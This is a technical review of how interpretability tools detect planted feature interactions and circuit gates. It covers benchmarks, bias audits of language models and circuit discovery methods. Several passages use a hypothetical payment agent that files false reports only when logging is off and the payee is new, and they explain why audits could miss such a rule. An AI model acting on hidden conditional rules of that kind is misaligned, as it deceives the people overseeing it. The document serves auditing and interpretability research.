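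The answer key has to decide which feature gets the credit for a joint effect. In one network, an on/off feature c changes the weight on a number x, say from 1 when c is off to 3 when it is on. For x = 1 with c on, the output is 3, and the answer key gives all 3 points to x and none to c. Shapley values give 2 to x and 1 to c, because c also affects the output. Accordingly, a sampling estimate of Shapley values had a mean squared error of 0.073 on these networks, while Integrated Gradients had an error of zero. This difference reflects a convention for sharing credit more than an ability to find interactions.

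For AND and OR, the answer key divides the credit equally among the features that would have to change. Integrated Gradients again had no error on the hand-set networks, but on trained networks its error was 0.044 for AND and 0.034 for OR. The benchmark can build XOR out of AND, OR and NOT, but it has no answer key for XOR.

The benchmark that Oh published in August 2026 tests interaction tools directly. It has eight functions of eight features, most of them with one or two interacting pairs:

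- additive: x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄, with no interaction
- pair: x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, tested with independent and with correlated features
- suppressor: 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃, where x₂ weakens the effect of x₁ and can reverse it
- two pairs: 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅
- XOR: the XOR of x₁ and x₂, plus 0.5x₃
- three-way: 10x₁x₂x₃
- conditional: 4x₁x₂ if x₅ is above 0.5, and x₁ otherwise

Oh ran every test both on the function itself, where any error came from the tool, and on models trained on noisy data from the function, where an error could also come from the model. This separates tool errors from model errors, which the NID test mixed together.

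For a single prediction with k true pairs, the score is the share of the tool's top k pairs that are true. The average leaves out the additive function, which has no true pairs.

| Tool | True function | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII, a Shapley-based index | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TreeSHAP interaction values | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
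| Oh's own method | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

When Oh averaged each pair's scores over 20 predictions, all three tools ranked the true pairs first for every function, including XOR. Some of the errors on single predictions therefore probably occurred because the true interaction was weak at those inputs. For example, the interaction from the product 5x₃x₄, measured against average inputs, is 5(x₃ − 0.5)(x₄ − 0.5). It is close to zero whenever either feature is near its average, so a small quirk of the trained model can outrank it. Oh found that his own method's performance dropped most on the two-pair and conditional functions, where sampling noise obscured weak true effects.

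Adding irrelevant features made detection only moderately worse. TreeSHAP's five top-ranked pairs included 80 percent of the five true pairs when there were ten features, and 74 percent when there were 200. Oh also tried a shortcut that ranks each feature by its joint effect with all the others combined, then tests pairs only among the top 12. All ten interacting features reached the top 12 at every size. Unlike a ranking by main effects, this shortcut does not discard the features of an XOR.

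### Searching inputs with hundreds of features

A prompt of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs of words and more than eight trillion groups of five. SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues built for inputs of this size, avoids testing them one by one. It assumes that only a few of the Fourier coefficients described earlier are large, and that these mostly belong to groups of at most five features. The search has four steps:

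1. SPEX combines eight random masking patterns in every possible way, which gives 256 masked versions of the prompt, and runs the model on each. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients for a different collection of feature groups.
2. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient. To find out which features it belongs to, SPEX picks some features, switches each between masked and unmasked in all 256 versions, and runs the model again. The total changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the switched features. For a group made up of words 3 and 7, switching word 3 reverses the sign, while switching both words leaves it unchanged.
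3. Each round of switching answers one yes-or-no question about the group. SPEX takes its questions from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. About 5 log₂ n questions identify a group of up to five features out of n.
4. SPEX does all this with three sets of random patterns. When it identifies a coefficient in one set, it removes it from the totals in the others, which can leave a single large coefficient where there used to be two.

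This takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs of the model, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features.

The assumption suits some gates much better than others. XOR of two features is an ideal target because it has only one large coefficient apart from the constant. An AND of d features spreads evenly over 2ᵈ coefficients, each of size 1/2ᵈ. Two features give four coefficients of 1/4, and five give 32 coefficients of 1/32. Twenty features give about a million coefficients of about a millionth each, which are far too many and too small to find. An OR of 20 features, such as a prompt that states the same fact in 20 places, has the same problem. A parity rule over 20 features has only one large coefficient, but 20 features is well above the limit of five.

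Kang and colleagues mainly measured how well the interactions SPEX finds predict the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked prompts. On that measure, SPEX beat methods that score single features by up to 20 percent. But a 20-part AND is true for about one random mask in a million, so there is a 99 percent chance that the test contains no such case. SPEX could then miss the AND completely without lowering its score. Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's results with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question, but those markings are not ground truth about the model.

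Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of model runs about tenfold by also assuming that when a group of features interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups do too. They checked this assumption on 20 examples from two tasks. For the strongest interactions, an average of more than 80 percent of the subgroups formed by leaving out one feature were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX therefore fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. They tested it on inputs of up to 512 words.

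An AND fits this assumption because all its subgroups have coefficients of the same size. XOR violates it because neither feature has any effect on average. A decision tree grows by choosing the single feature that best splits the data, and with random masks neither XOR feature looks better than an irrelevant word. The tree might split on one of them by chance and then split on the other, but this is unlikely with hundreds of words in the input. Butler and colleagues' synthetic test couldn't expose this weakness because they built its function from interactions that come with their subgroups. So ProxySPEX may work well on ordinary text but poorly on a planted XOR.

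### Results by gate, order and strength

| Planted interaction | Where tools find it | Where they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two or three features | Nearly always on the true function; in most predictions of trained models | Predictions where a feature is close to its average |
| AND or OR of a few features | With most second-difference methods, given a suitable baseline | Contexts in which another condition switches the effect off |
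| XOR or a test of equality | Shapley-based indices with a suitable baseline; SPEX should suit it | Baselines of zeros; probably ProxySPEX |
| AND of about 20 features | Archipelago, if one of its two contexts meets the other conditions | Random sampling; SPEX; networks trained on random data |
| Several pairs that share features | Pairwise rankings | NID's search for larger groups, which tends to merge them |
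| Weak interaction | Averages over many predictions | Single predictions; formulas like F7, where the model may not have learned it |

The evidence is thinnest on how an interaction's strength affects detection, because these tests mostly compare different functions instead of gradually weakening one interaction. F7 and Oh's results both suggest that weak interactions are hard to find, but neither shows how weak an interaction can be before a tool fails to detect it.

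The input a tool starts from matters as much as the type of gate. Archipelago, SPEX and the Shapley-based indices usually explain one input at a time, and they test only combinations of that input's values with values from a baseline. Suppose an auditor of the payment agent explains an honest report with the log on and a known payee, and uses another ordinary payment as the baseline. Every combination the tool tries then has the log on and a known payee, so it correctly reports no interaction. Starting from a false report would avoid this, but the auditor would first have to find one. NID doesn't need such an example, but it can find the rule only if the network has learned it. NID was also designed for simple networks with a fixed list of inputs, not for language models.

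## Additive effects mistaken for interactions

A tool with a high detection rate and a low false positive rate can still be wrong in most of what it reports, because real interactions are usually rare among all possible pairs of features. Suppose that 10 of 738 pairs interact, and a tool finds nine of them but also reports 5 percent of the other 728. It then reports nine real interactions and about 36 false ones, so four in five of its reports are wrong.

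The errors also tend to involve pairs of features that each have a strong main effect. Such features can look as if they interact when their effects only add. Rahul and colleagues found this mistake in a common rule for auditing how language models treat people with more than one marginalised identity.

### How 3 and 4 make 5

In such an audit, a model reads short descriptions of people and rates each person on several scales. Many auditors report an interaction when the ratings for people with two identities differ more from a reference group's ratings than the ratings for people with either identity alone do.

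Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model that rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is rated 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression than the Hindu man. Her distance from him is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is more than 3 or 4, so the rule reports an interaction where there is none.

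To see when this happens, let u and v be the two shifts, each a list with one number per scale, and let u be the longer. Without an interaction, the combination shifts by u + v, and the rule reports it if |u + v| is greater than |u|. Since

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2u·v

the rule gives a false alarm exactly when u·v > −|v|²/2. Here u·v is the dot product, which multiplies the two shifts scale by scale and adds the results. It is zero in the example because the shifts are on different scales. For two shifts of equal length, the condition holds whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees, so the rule stays silent on additive effects only if they strongly oppose each other. In data that Rahul and colleagues built without interactions, 75.5 percent of combinations lay farther from the average than both of their parts.

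The rule can also miss real interactions. If one identity raises anxiety by 3 points and another lowers it by 4, addition predicts a shift of −1. An interaction could make the combined shift −2.5 instead, but the rule would not detect it because −2.5 is still closer to the reference than −4.

### Distance from the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues instead measure how far a combination lies from the sum of its parts. They fit a linear regression that predicts each person's ratings by adding one effect for every identity the person has, with no terms for combinations. The difference between a person's actual ratings and this prediction is the residual. The additive residual distance (ARD) of a subgroup is the length of its average residual:

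δ = |average of (actual − predicted) over the subgroup|

If the model's ratings of Muslim women lie 1.5 points from the additive prediction, δ is 1.5 whatever the direction, but the older rule's result depends on the direction. Without an interaction, the combination in the example lies 1 point farther out than the larger of its parts. Adding 1.5 points in the direction of the sum raises that margin to 2.5, but adding them at a right angle to the sum raises it only to 1.22.

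One interacting subgroup distorts the additive fit for others, so a large δ doesn't always show which combination is unusual. If the four cells of the payment agent's table are equally common, the best additive prediction is off by 1/4 in every cell, even though only one cell contains a false report.

### Why shuffling tests the wrong hypothesis

Chance variation makes δ greater than zero in almost every subgroup, so an auditor needs to know how large δ gets when there is no interaction. A common method is to repeatedly shuffle the identities among the people and recalculate δ. But shuffling removes the main effects along with any interaction, so a subgroup in the real data can stand out from the shuffled data even when identity affects the ratings only additively.

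The Freedman–Lane null, named after David Freedman and David Lane, who published the idea in 1983, keeps the main effects. Rahul and colleagues apply it in three steps:

1. They keep each person's additive prediction and flip the sign of that person's residual at random. Someone with a predicted score of 6 and an actual score of 8 gets either 8 or 4.
2. They refit the regression and recalculate δ for every subgroup. An interaction pushes all the residuals in its subgroup the same way, so flipping about half of them cancels it.
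3. They repeat this 2,000 times, adjust for subgroup size, and set the threshold so that only 5 percent of these datasets have any subgroup above it.

The test of the method used synthetic datasets with and without planted interactions. The 150 datasets without planted interactions kept the main effects from three language models' answers, and each dataset had 738 subgroups.

| Measure | Null | False flags per dataset | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
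|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 100% | 48% | 6% |
| Older rule | Freedman–Lane | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32% | 99% |
| ARD | Freedman–Lane | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84% | 99% |

Changing the null removed almost all the false alarms, and changing the measure then raised the detection rate from 32 to 84 percent. The older rule's main weakness was in detecting interactions at a right angle to the sum. When interactions were 0.4 standard deviations of the variation that the additive model leaves unexplained, the older rule detected none of those at a right angle, while ARD detected 53 percent. For interactions that pointed the same way as the sum, the older rule detected 43 percent and ARD detected 38 percent.

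The 84 percent somewhat overstates ARD's performance, because the planted pattern copied subgroups that ARD had already flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues also planted a single interaction in a randomly chosen subgroup and varied the interaction's size. ARD detected none of these interactions at 0.2 standard deviations, 6 percent at 0.5 and 90 percent at 1. An auditor could therefore miss most moderate interactions even with a well-calibrated test.

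Much of the improvement does not require ARD. A regression with an interaction term for each subgroup and error estimates that allow for unequal noise found 76 percent of the planted pattern and gave a false flag in 9.3 percent of datasets. When an interaction affected only one of the 82 questions, the regression found 97 percent, compared with 53 percent for ARD, although about half of the regression's flags were wrong.

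### How rounding creates interactions

The models' actual answers are whole numbers, and rounding can turn additive effects into interactions. Suppose a model's underlying score is 2.2 with neither of two identities, and each identity adds 0.2. The score is then 2.4 with one identity and 2.6 with both. These three scores round to 2, 2 and 3, so the second difference of the rounded answers is 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1, the same as for AND.

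When Rahul and colleagues rounded their synthetic answers, the rounding created interactions large enough for ARD to detect in an average of about three subgroups per dataset. ARD gave a false flag in 40 percent of datasets when every flag counted as an error, as their pre-registered plan required, and in 20 percent when flags on those subgroups did not count. Several published alternatives gave false flags in 73 to 100 percent of datasets.

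The older rule with the Freedman–Lane null gave false flags less often than ARD, in only 5.3 percent of the rounded datasets. When the planted interactions were two standard deviations in size, the older rule found 69 percent of them, and 98 percent of its flags were correct. ARD found 78 percent, and 72 percent of its flags were correct. When the interactions were half that size, the older rule found only 5 percent and ARD found 30 percent.

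A further check suggests that ARD was detecting real interactions on the answer scale. When Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the share of datasets that ARD flagged fell to 4.7 percent. The earlier flags therefore count as false alarms only if the ground truth describes the underlying scores rather than the rounded answers.

### What the audit found

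The real audit used 10,000 invented descriptions of Indian people, which varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Thirteen open models answered 82 questions about each person. After Rahul and colleagues combined the answers into nine trait scores, ARD flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups per model, or 3.0 percent. The older rule with shuffled identities flagged 52, and only about nine were on both lists. The older rule therefore seems to have overstated the number of interactions and missed many of them.

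About a third of ARD's flags involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation. Rahul and colleagues checked these flags by changing only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions and calculating the second difference for each person. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced a clear interaction in all 13 models. The same kind of test found an interaction between caste and class in 12 models. The main audit had missed it because too few descriptions contained each combination, so the missing flag was not evidence that the effects of caste and class were additive.

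The effects were small on any one scale. A typical model rated a queer transgender person's anxiety 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate labels predicted. The direction of the effect also depended on the prompt's wording. The anxiety effect was negative in 10 of 13 models with the original prompts, but in only five of 12 with one rewording and one of 12 with another. In a smaller new sample, about half of the flagged subgroups were flagged again. Some isolated flags may also be artifacts of the answer scale, since the real answers were rounded. The study measures what models attribute to imaginary people, and an interaction in those ratings does not necessarily harm anyone.

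### Fake features as a control

The same confusion affects tools that look for interactions learned by a neural network. In *DeepROCK*, Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) tried to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are false. For every real feature, their method generates a "knockoff", a fake feature with the same pattern of correlations but no additional information about the output. The network trains on both, and its first layer combines each feature and its knockoff into one value, with equal starting weights, so that the two compete.

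Any reported interaction that involves a knockoff is false, so counting these helps estimate how many reported interactions between real features are false. Suppose 20 pairs of real features, five pairs that mix a real feature with a knockoff, and one pair of knockoffs pass a cutoff. The estimated number of false pairs among the 20 is 5 − 1 = 4. The subtraction avoids double counting, because two irrelevant features can form a mixed pair in two ways, depending on which one the knockoff replaces. DeepROCK chooses the lowest cutoff that keeps the estimated false share below a target.

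At first this failed for much the same reason as shuffling identities. Two features with strong main effects tend to get a high interaction score even if they don't interact. Knockoffs have no main effects, so pairs that include them score too low for a fair comparison. DeepROCK corrects for this by dividing each pair's score by the importance of its two features:

corrected score = |pair score| / √(|importance of first| × |importance of second|)

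Chen and colleagues tested DeepROCK on the ten formulas from the NID study, adding 20 irrelevant features to the original ten and setting a target false discovery rate of 20 percent. Without the correction, DeepROCK found nearly all the true pairs, but its false discovery rate exceeded the target. The correction kept the rate well below 20 percent. The AUC was similar either way, except on the difficult formula F7 with scores based on the network's weights, so a tester who looked only at the AUC would have seen little sign of the false discoveries.

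Dividing by main effects can overcorrect. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, show this with H², an older measure that divides a pair's interaction variance by the total variance of its joint effect. For 10x₁ + x₁x₂, with each feature equal to −1 or 1, the interaction scores 1/101. If a trained model also contains a tiny error such as 0.001x₃x₄, that pair gets the maximum score of 1, because x₃ and x₄ have no main effects. In tests on boosted trees, H² placed 48 percent of true pairs among its top 15, compared with 88 percent for the same measure without the division. DeepROCK uses a different formula but could have a similar weakness.

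### Testing the newer methods on additive data

DeepROCK's successor, Diamond, subtracts main effects instead of dividing by them. It predicts each pair's interaction score from the two features' individual scores and keeps the residual, much as ARD does with identities. In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported that Diamond kept false discoveries below the 20 percent target for several kinds of model on the ten formulas.

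All ten formulas contain interactions, so tests on them could not show what Diamond does when there are none. Gao and Sun tested it on data with 50 features, generated from the additive formula sin x₆ + 0.5x₇² + 0.5x₈. Diamond reported at least one interaction in 90 percent of runs with boosted trees and 65 percent with a neural network. Because every interaction reported on additive data is false, these percentages are its false discovery rates, and both are far above the target. In 96 percent of the false pairs from the boosted trees, both features had main effects. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) proves approximate control of false discoveries in deep networks, but only for selecting single features.

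Gao and Sun's own method, LENS, trains two models on separate data. For each pair of features, it makes a table of the first model's average predictions and subtracts the row and column averages to remove the main effects. It reports the pair only if the second model reproduces enough of the remaining pattern and the reproduced part is at least 2 percent as large as the spread of the model's predictions. On the additive data with 50 features, LENS reported a pair in 10 percent of runs with boosted trees and in none with a neural network.

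The minimum size is essential because two models trained in the same way can make the same small errors. Without this minimum, the neural network version reported an average of 403 false pairs on the additive data. However, the minimum also makes LENS ignore weak interactions. Among pairs in the ten formulas that exceeded the 2 percent minimum, LENS found 91 percent with boosted trees, and Diamond found 45 percent. That threshold favors LENS, but the gap was similar with a threshold of 1 percent.

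Gao and Sun also found errors in the formulas' answer key, which counts two features as interacting if they appear in the same term. Two of its 104 "true" pairs do not interact. For example, one formula contains |x₆ + x₇|, which is an interaction only when the sum can be negative. That was the case in the original NID test, but the later tests used values between 0 and 1, so the term is just x₆ + x₇. A tool that correctly left out this pair would be penalized for missing an interaction.

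Correlated features remain difficult. Gao and Sun planted the interaction x₀x₁ and added noisy copies of both features. In 19 of 20 runs, LENS with boosted trees reported the true pair and two pairs involving copies. Two of those three pairs were false according to the formula that generated the data, but the trained trees had used the copies to compute part of the interaction, so the reports were correct as a description of the model.

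## Circuit discovery on AND and OR gates

Tools that test for interactions among inputs don't show where in a network the interaction happens. Circuit discovery tools are meant to locate it by patching components or the connections between them (edges), usually one at a time. Whether this reveals a gate's inputs depends on the type of gate and the direction of the patch.

### Corrupting and restoring

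Activation patching usually needs two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour under study and a corrupted one that doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two ways of using them. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by running the model on the clean prompt, replacing the component's values with those from the corrupted prompt, and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient by running the model on the corrupted prompt, putting back the component's clean values, and checking whether the behaviour returns.

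Suppose components A and B feed into C, which determines the output, and all three are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If C computes AND, corrupting A alone turns C off, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C computes OR, corrupting A alone does nothing because B keeps C on, but restoring A alone turns C on. The same is true of B.

| Gate | Output when noising one input | Output when denoising one input | Noising exposes | Denoising exposes |
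|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | A, B and C | C only |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | C only | A, B and C |

Neither direction measures the interaction alone, but the two together do. Let A's effect be the output with A clean minus the output with A corrupted. Its effect in the noising run minus its effect in the denoising run is

[f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

This is the second difference. In a larger network, the same subtraction gives the second difference between A and all the other components treated as one group.

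The payment agent's rule can also look like AND or OR depending on which prompt is used as the clean one. If the clean prompt has the log off and a new payee, and the corrupted prompt has the log on and a known payee, noising exposes both conditions. If the tester swaps the prompts, it exposes neither.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring its output also restores the effect of everything that feeds into it. A tester who only denoised might conclude that the neuron produces the completion alone and miss that it combines two inputs.

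OR gates occur in real language models as backups. When researchers disable certain attention heads that copy a name into the answer, other heads take over. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the replacement is usually incomplete. In one study, backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, which left 30 percent for noising to detect. An exact OR gate is therefore a harder test for noising than a typical backup.

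### The toy OR gate

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which automates noising. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries replacing the value on each incoming edge with its corrupted value. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

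Conmy and colleagues adapted two older methods to compare with ACDC. Subnetwork probing trains a mask (numbers that determine which components to keep) to preserve the output with as few components as possible. HISP (head importance score for pruning) ranks components using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each component.

They tested all three on a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that both output 1. Its MLP computed

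1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the heads' outputs. This is 0 when both heads are off and 1 otherwise, so it is an OR gate. ACDC found only one of the heads. It removed the first one it tried, because the second kept the output at 1, and then had to keep the second. Subnetwork probing also found one head, along with several unnecessary nodes that Conmy and colleagues could only partly explain. HISP found neither.

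HISP fails because both gradients are zero when both heads are on. At that point, 1 − x − y is −1, which is on the flat part of the ReLU, so a small change in either head has no effect, even though switching off both heads would change the output from 1 to 0.

Conmy and colleagues thought the problem was easy to fix and that explaining ordinary language models should come first. That priority was reasonable in 2023, but an auditor looking for a planted OR gate can't ignore the problem.

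### AND, OR and ADDER

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this example. It describes circuits as combinations of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs' separate contributions, so its inputs don't interact.

They then worked out which inputs three kinds of method would find. Greedy search, as in ACDC, removes edges one after another. Linear estimation, as in edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean values by a gradient. Learned masks, as in EdgePruning, choose all the edges together through training. The last two columns of the table show whether the resulting circuit can reproduce the behaviour alone and whether removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. Chen and colleagues call these properties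 faithfulness and completeness.

| Direction | Method | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | ADDER inputs found | Works alone | Removal destroys behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Greedy search | All | One | All | Yes | No |
| Noising | Linear estimation | All | None | All | No | No |
| Noising | Learned mask | All | One | All | Yes | No |
| Denoising | Greedy search | One | All | All | No | Yes |
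| Denoising | Linear estimation | None | All | All | No | No |
| Denoising | Learned mask | One | All | All | No | Yes |

The proof takes each gate in turn, assuming that it feeds directly into the output. Linear estimation scores each edge with all the others unchanged, so under noising both inputs to an OR gate look useless. Greedy search finds one of the two inputs because it leaves earlier removals in place. A learned mask also keeps one, since the circuit would fail if both were removed, and drops the other to use fewer edges.

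The last two columns follow from how each gate works. A circuit can work alone with one input to each OR gate, but it needs every input to each AND and ADDER gate. Removing the circuit destroys the behaviour only if the circuit contains every input to each OR gate, because any input left behind would keep the gate on. One input to each AND gate is enough, because the gate fails without it.

Chen and colleagues tested the table's predictions on a toy transformer like Conmy and colleagues'. The MLP computed ReLU(s − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − s) for OR and ReLU(s) for ADDER, where s is the sum of the two heads' outputs. ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning found the inputs that the table predicts in both directions. The OR input that ACDC found depended on its search order, and the one that EdgePruning found depended on the mask's starting values. OR gates are therefore one reason repeated searches can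 return different but valid circuits.

The analysis leaves out EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient along a path from the corrupted values to the clean ones. For the toy OR gate, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each input gets a score of about 1/2. For AND, the halves are reversed and the score is again about 1/2. So EAP-IG can find both inputs to either gate in one direction, but its scores don't distinguish the gates.

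### Combining the two directions

To find every input, Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising. Their version of ACDC adds an edge's effects under both and removes the edge only if the total is below the threshold. Their version of EAP adds the two gradient estimates, and their version of EdgePruning trains one mask for noising and one for denoising, then averages them.

They tested the combined method in GPT-2 small on three tasks: choosing a name to complete a sentence, choosing a later year, and making a pronoun agree with its noun. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing the noising circuits did, especially with EAP. When the circuits ran alone, the combined and noising versions performed about equally well with ACDC and EdgePruning, but the combined version was clearly better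 with EAP. Denoising alone did worst on average.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For 5,000-edge circuits on the name task, two noising circuits from EdgePruning differed on about 510 more edges than two combined circuits did. The gap was 127 edges for ACDC and about 15 for EAP. The small gap for EAP fits the prediction that it does not select arbitrarily among OR inputs.

Chen and colleagues also labelled an edge AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it both ways. Among the edges ACDC found on the name task, AND edges into a given component usually came from components with different jobs, while OR edges into a given component usually came from components that shared a job. This is plausible because an OR gate can connect components that back each other up.

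However, the labelling rule conflicts with the table above. Greedy search finds one input to an OR gate under noising and both inputs under denoising. The rule therefore labels the input found in both cases ADDER, although it belongs to the same gate as the input labelled OR. The rule also mislabels one input of an AND gate in this way, and learned masks have the same problem. Only linear estimation should label both inputs correctly.

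As a check, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one, as it should, while removing two ADDER edges changed it much more than removing one. Removing one OR edge changed the output little, but this is weak evidence for the label, because an edge counts as OR only if noising missed it.

### When the two circuits don't line up

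The labels also depend on how many edges each direction keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges appear only in it and are labeled AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, some are labeled OR. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment and measure it by comparing the effect of removing one edge with the effect of removing two. They held a noising circuit for the name task at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Misalignment was acceptable when the two circuits were about the same size, so they assumed equal sizes in their other experiments.

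Assuming that the two circuits are the same size can itself cause errors. If a model has 40 AND edges, 10 OR edges and 50 ADDER edges, a perfect linear method should find 90 edges by noising and 60 by denoising. Forcing the circuits to be the same size makes at least one of them wrong. It also makes the number of AND labels equal the number of OR labels, because two sets of equal size have the same number of unshared members. Chen and colleagues report that ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three edge types and attribute this to its search strategy, but the assumption of equal sizes could explain why the AND and OR counts were similar.

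The proportions also changed with the method. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also found few AND edges, so these results can't be taken as a complete count of the gates in GPT-2.

### XOR and majority gates

No combination of Chen and colleagues' three gates (AND, OR and ADDER) can produce XOR, because turning on an input never lowers the output of those gates but can lower the output of XOR. A network can compute XOR by subtracting AND from OR, but if one MLP block does the whole computation, a circuit tool shows only two edges leading into that block.

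Suppose both inputs to XOR are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the output is 0 on both. Corrupting either input alone raises the output to 1, and so does restoring either input alone. Both directions therefore detect both inputs, and the edges are labelled ADDER, which means no interaction, even though XOR has a larger second difference in magnitude than AND or OR.

The signs of the effects would reveal the mistake. An XOR input has an effect of −1 in the noising run and 1 in the denoising run, while an ADDER input has the same effect in both. The combined version of ACDC loses the sign because it measures only the size of the change in the output. The combined version of EAP keeps the signs but adds the estimates. If the gate computes x + y − 2ReLU(x + y − 1) and EAP measures its output directly, the estimates cancel and both inputs score zero. EAP-IG also gives both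 inputs about zero, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect would give −2, the correct second difference.

XOR gates are also difficult because most circuit discovery uses pairs of prompts with different correct answers. An XOR gate's output changes only if exactly one input changes, so each pair can reveal only one input. Noising and denoising would find both inputs if the dataset had some pairs that change A and others that change B, but the rule would still label them ADDER.

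A majority gate is on when at least two of its three inputs are on. Corrupting one input when all three are on doesn't turn the gate off, and restoring one when all three are off doesn't turn it on. Linear estimation scores each edge with all the others unchanged, so it would miss every input even when it combines corruption and restoration. Greedy search would do better because it leaves earlier removals in place. It would drop the first input it tried and keep the other two.

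One-at-a-time searches can also keep too much. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a network that takes the XOR of six components:

x₂, x₁, x₁, (x₁ XOR x₂), (x₁ XOR x₂), 0

The repeated components cancel, so the output is always x₂ and the first component alone is sufficient. But removing any single component except the constant 0 changes the output for some input. A greedy search that requires exact agreement would therefore stop with five components, four of them unnecessary. Removing both copies of x₁ together would not change the output.

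### Scores on InterpBench

These gates show how a method can fail, but not how often it fails on a larger planted circuit. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models of InterpBench, the collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits. They scored each method by its AUC for ranking edges in the circuit above edges outside it.

ACDC did best overall, but its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. The table's middle column gives the probability that ACDC's AUC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's AUC on another randomly chosen model, counting ties as half.

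| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Every method except EAP beat ACDC on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. Where ACDC did beat EAP and subnetwork probing, the models' very small gradients may be part of the reason.

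Conmy and colleagues had already found that ACDC's results depended on the replacement values. On two compiled Tracr models, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from other inputs.

### Later scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking with a larger benchmark, *MIB*. They tested circuit discovery methods on ordinary language models and on one transformer that they had trained to follow a known circuit for the name task. The table compares the AUC for edges in the planted circuit with the gap in behaviour between GPT-2 small and its circuits on the same task, averaged over many circuit sizes. A gap of zero is best.

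| Method | AUC on the planted circuit | Gap on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over internal values | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average replacement values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, optimised replacement values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, values from a contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
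| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

EAP, which had done much worse than ACDC in 2024, now ranked near the top, although Mueller and colleagues did not test ACDC. Patching every edge exactly did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit, even though it had the smallest gap on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also note that scoring edges separately may not predict what happens when several are removed together. Separate scoring can't be the whole explanation, since EAP also scores edges separately, and the learned mask, which considers many edges at once, did not come first.

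With only one planted circuit, small differences between the methods mean little. But the exact-patching result is a reason not to choose a tool by how well its circuits reproduce behaviour.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the MIB benchmark in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of several methods and choosing edges in better ways both improved the behavioural results, but the report gives no score on the planted circuit for any of the new methods.

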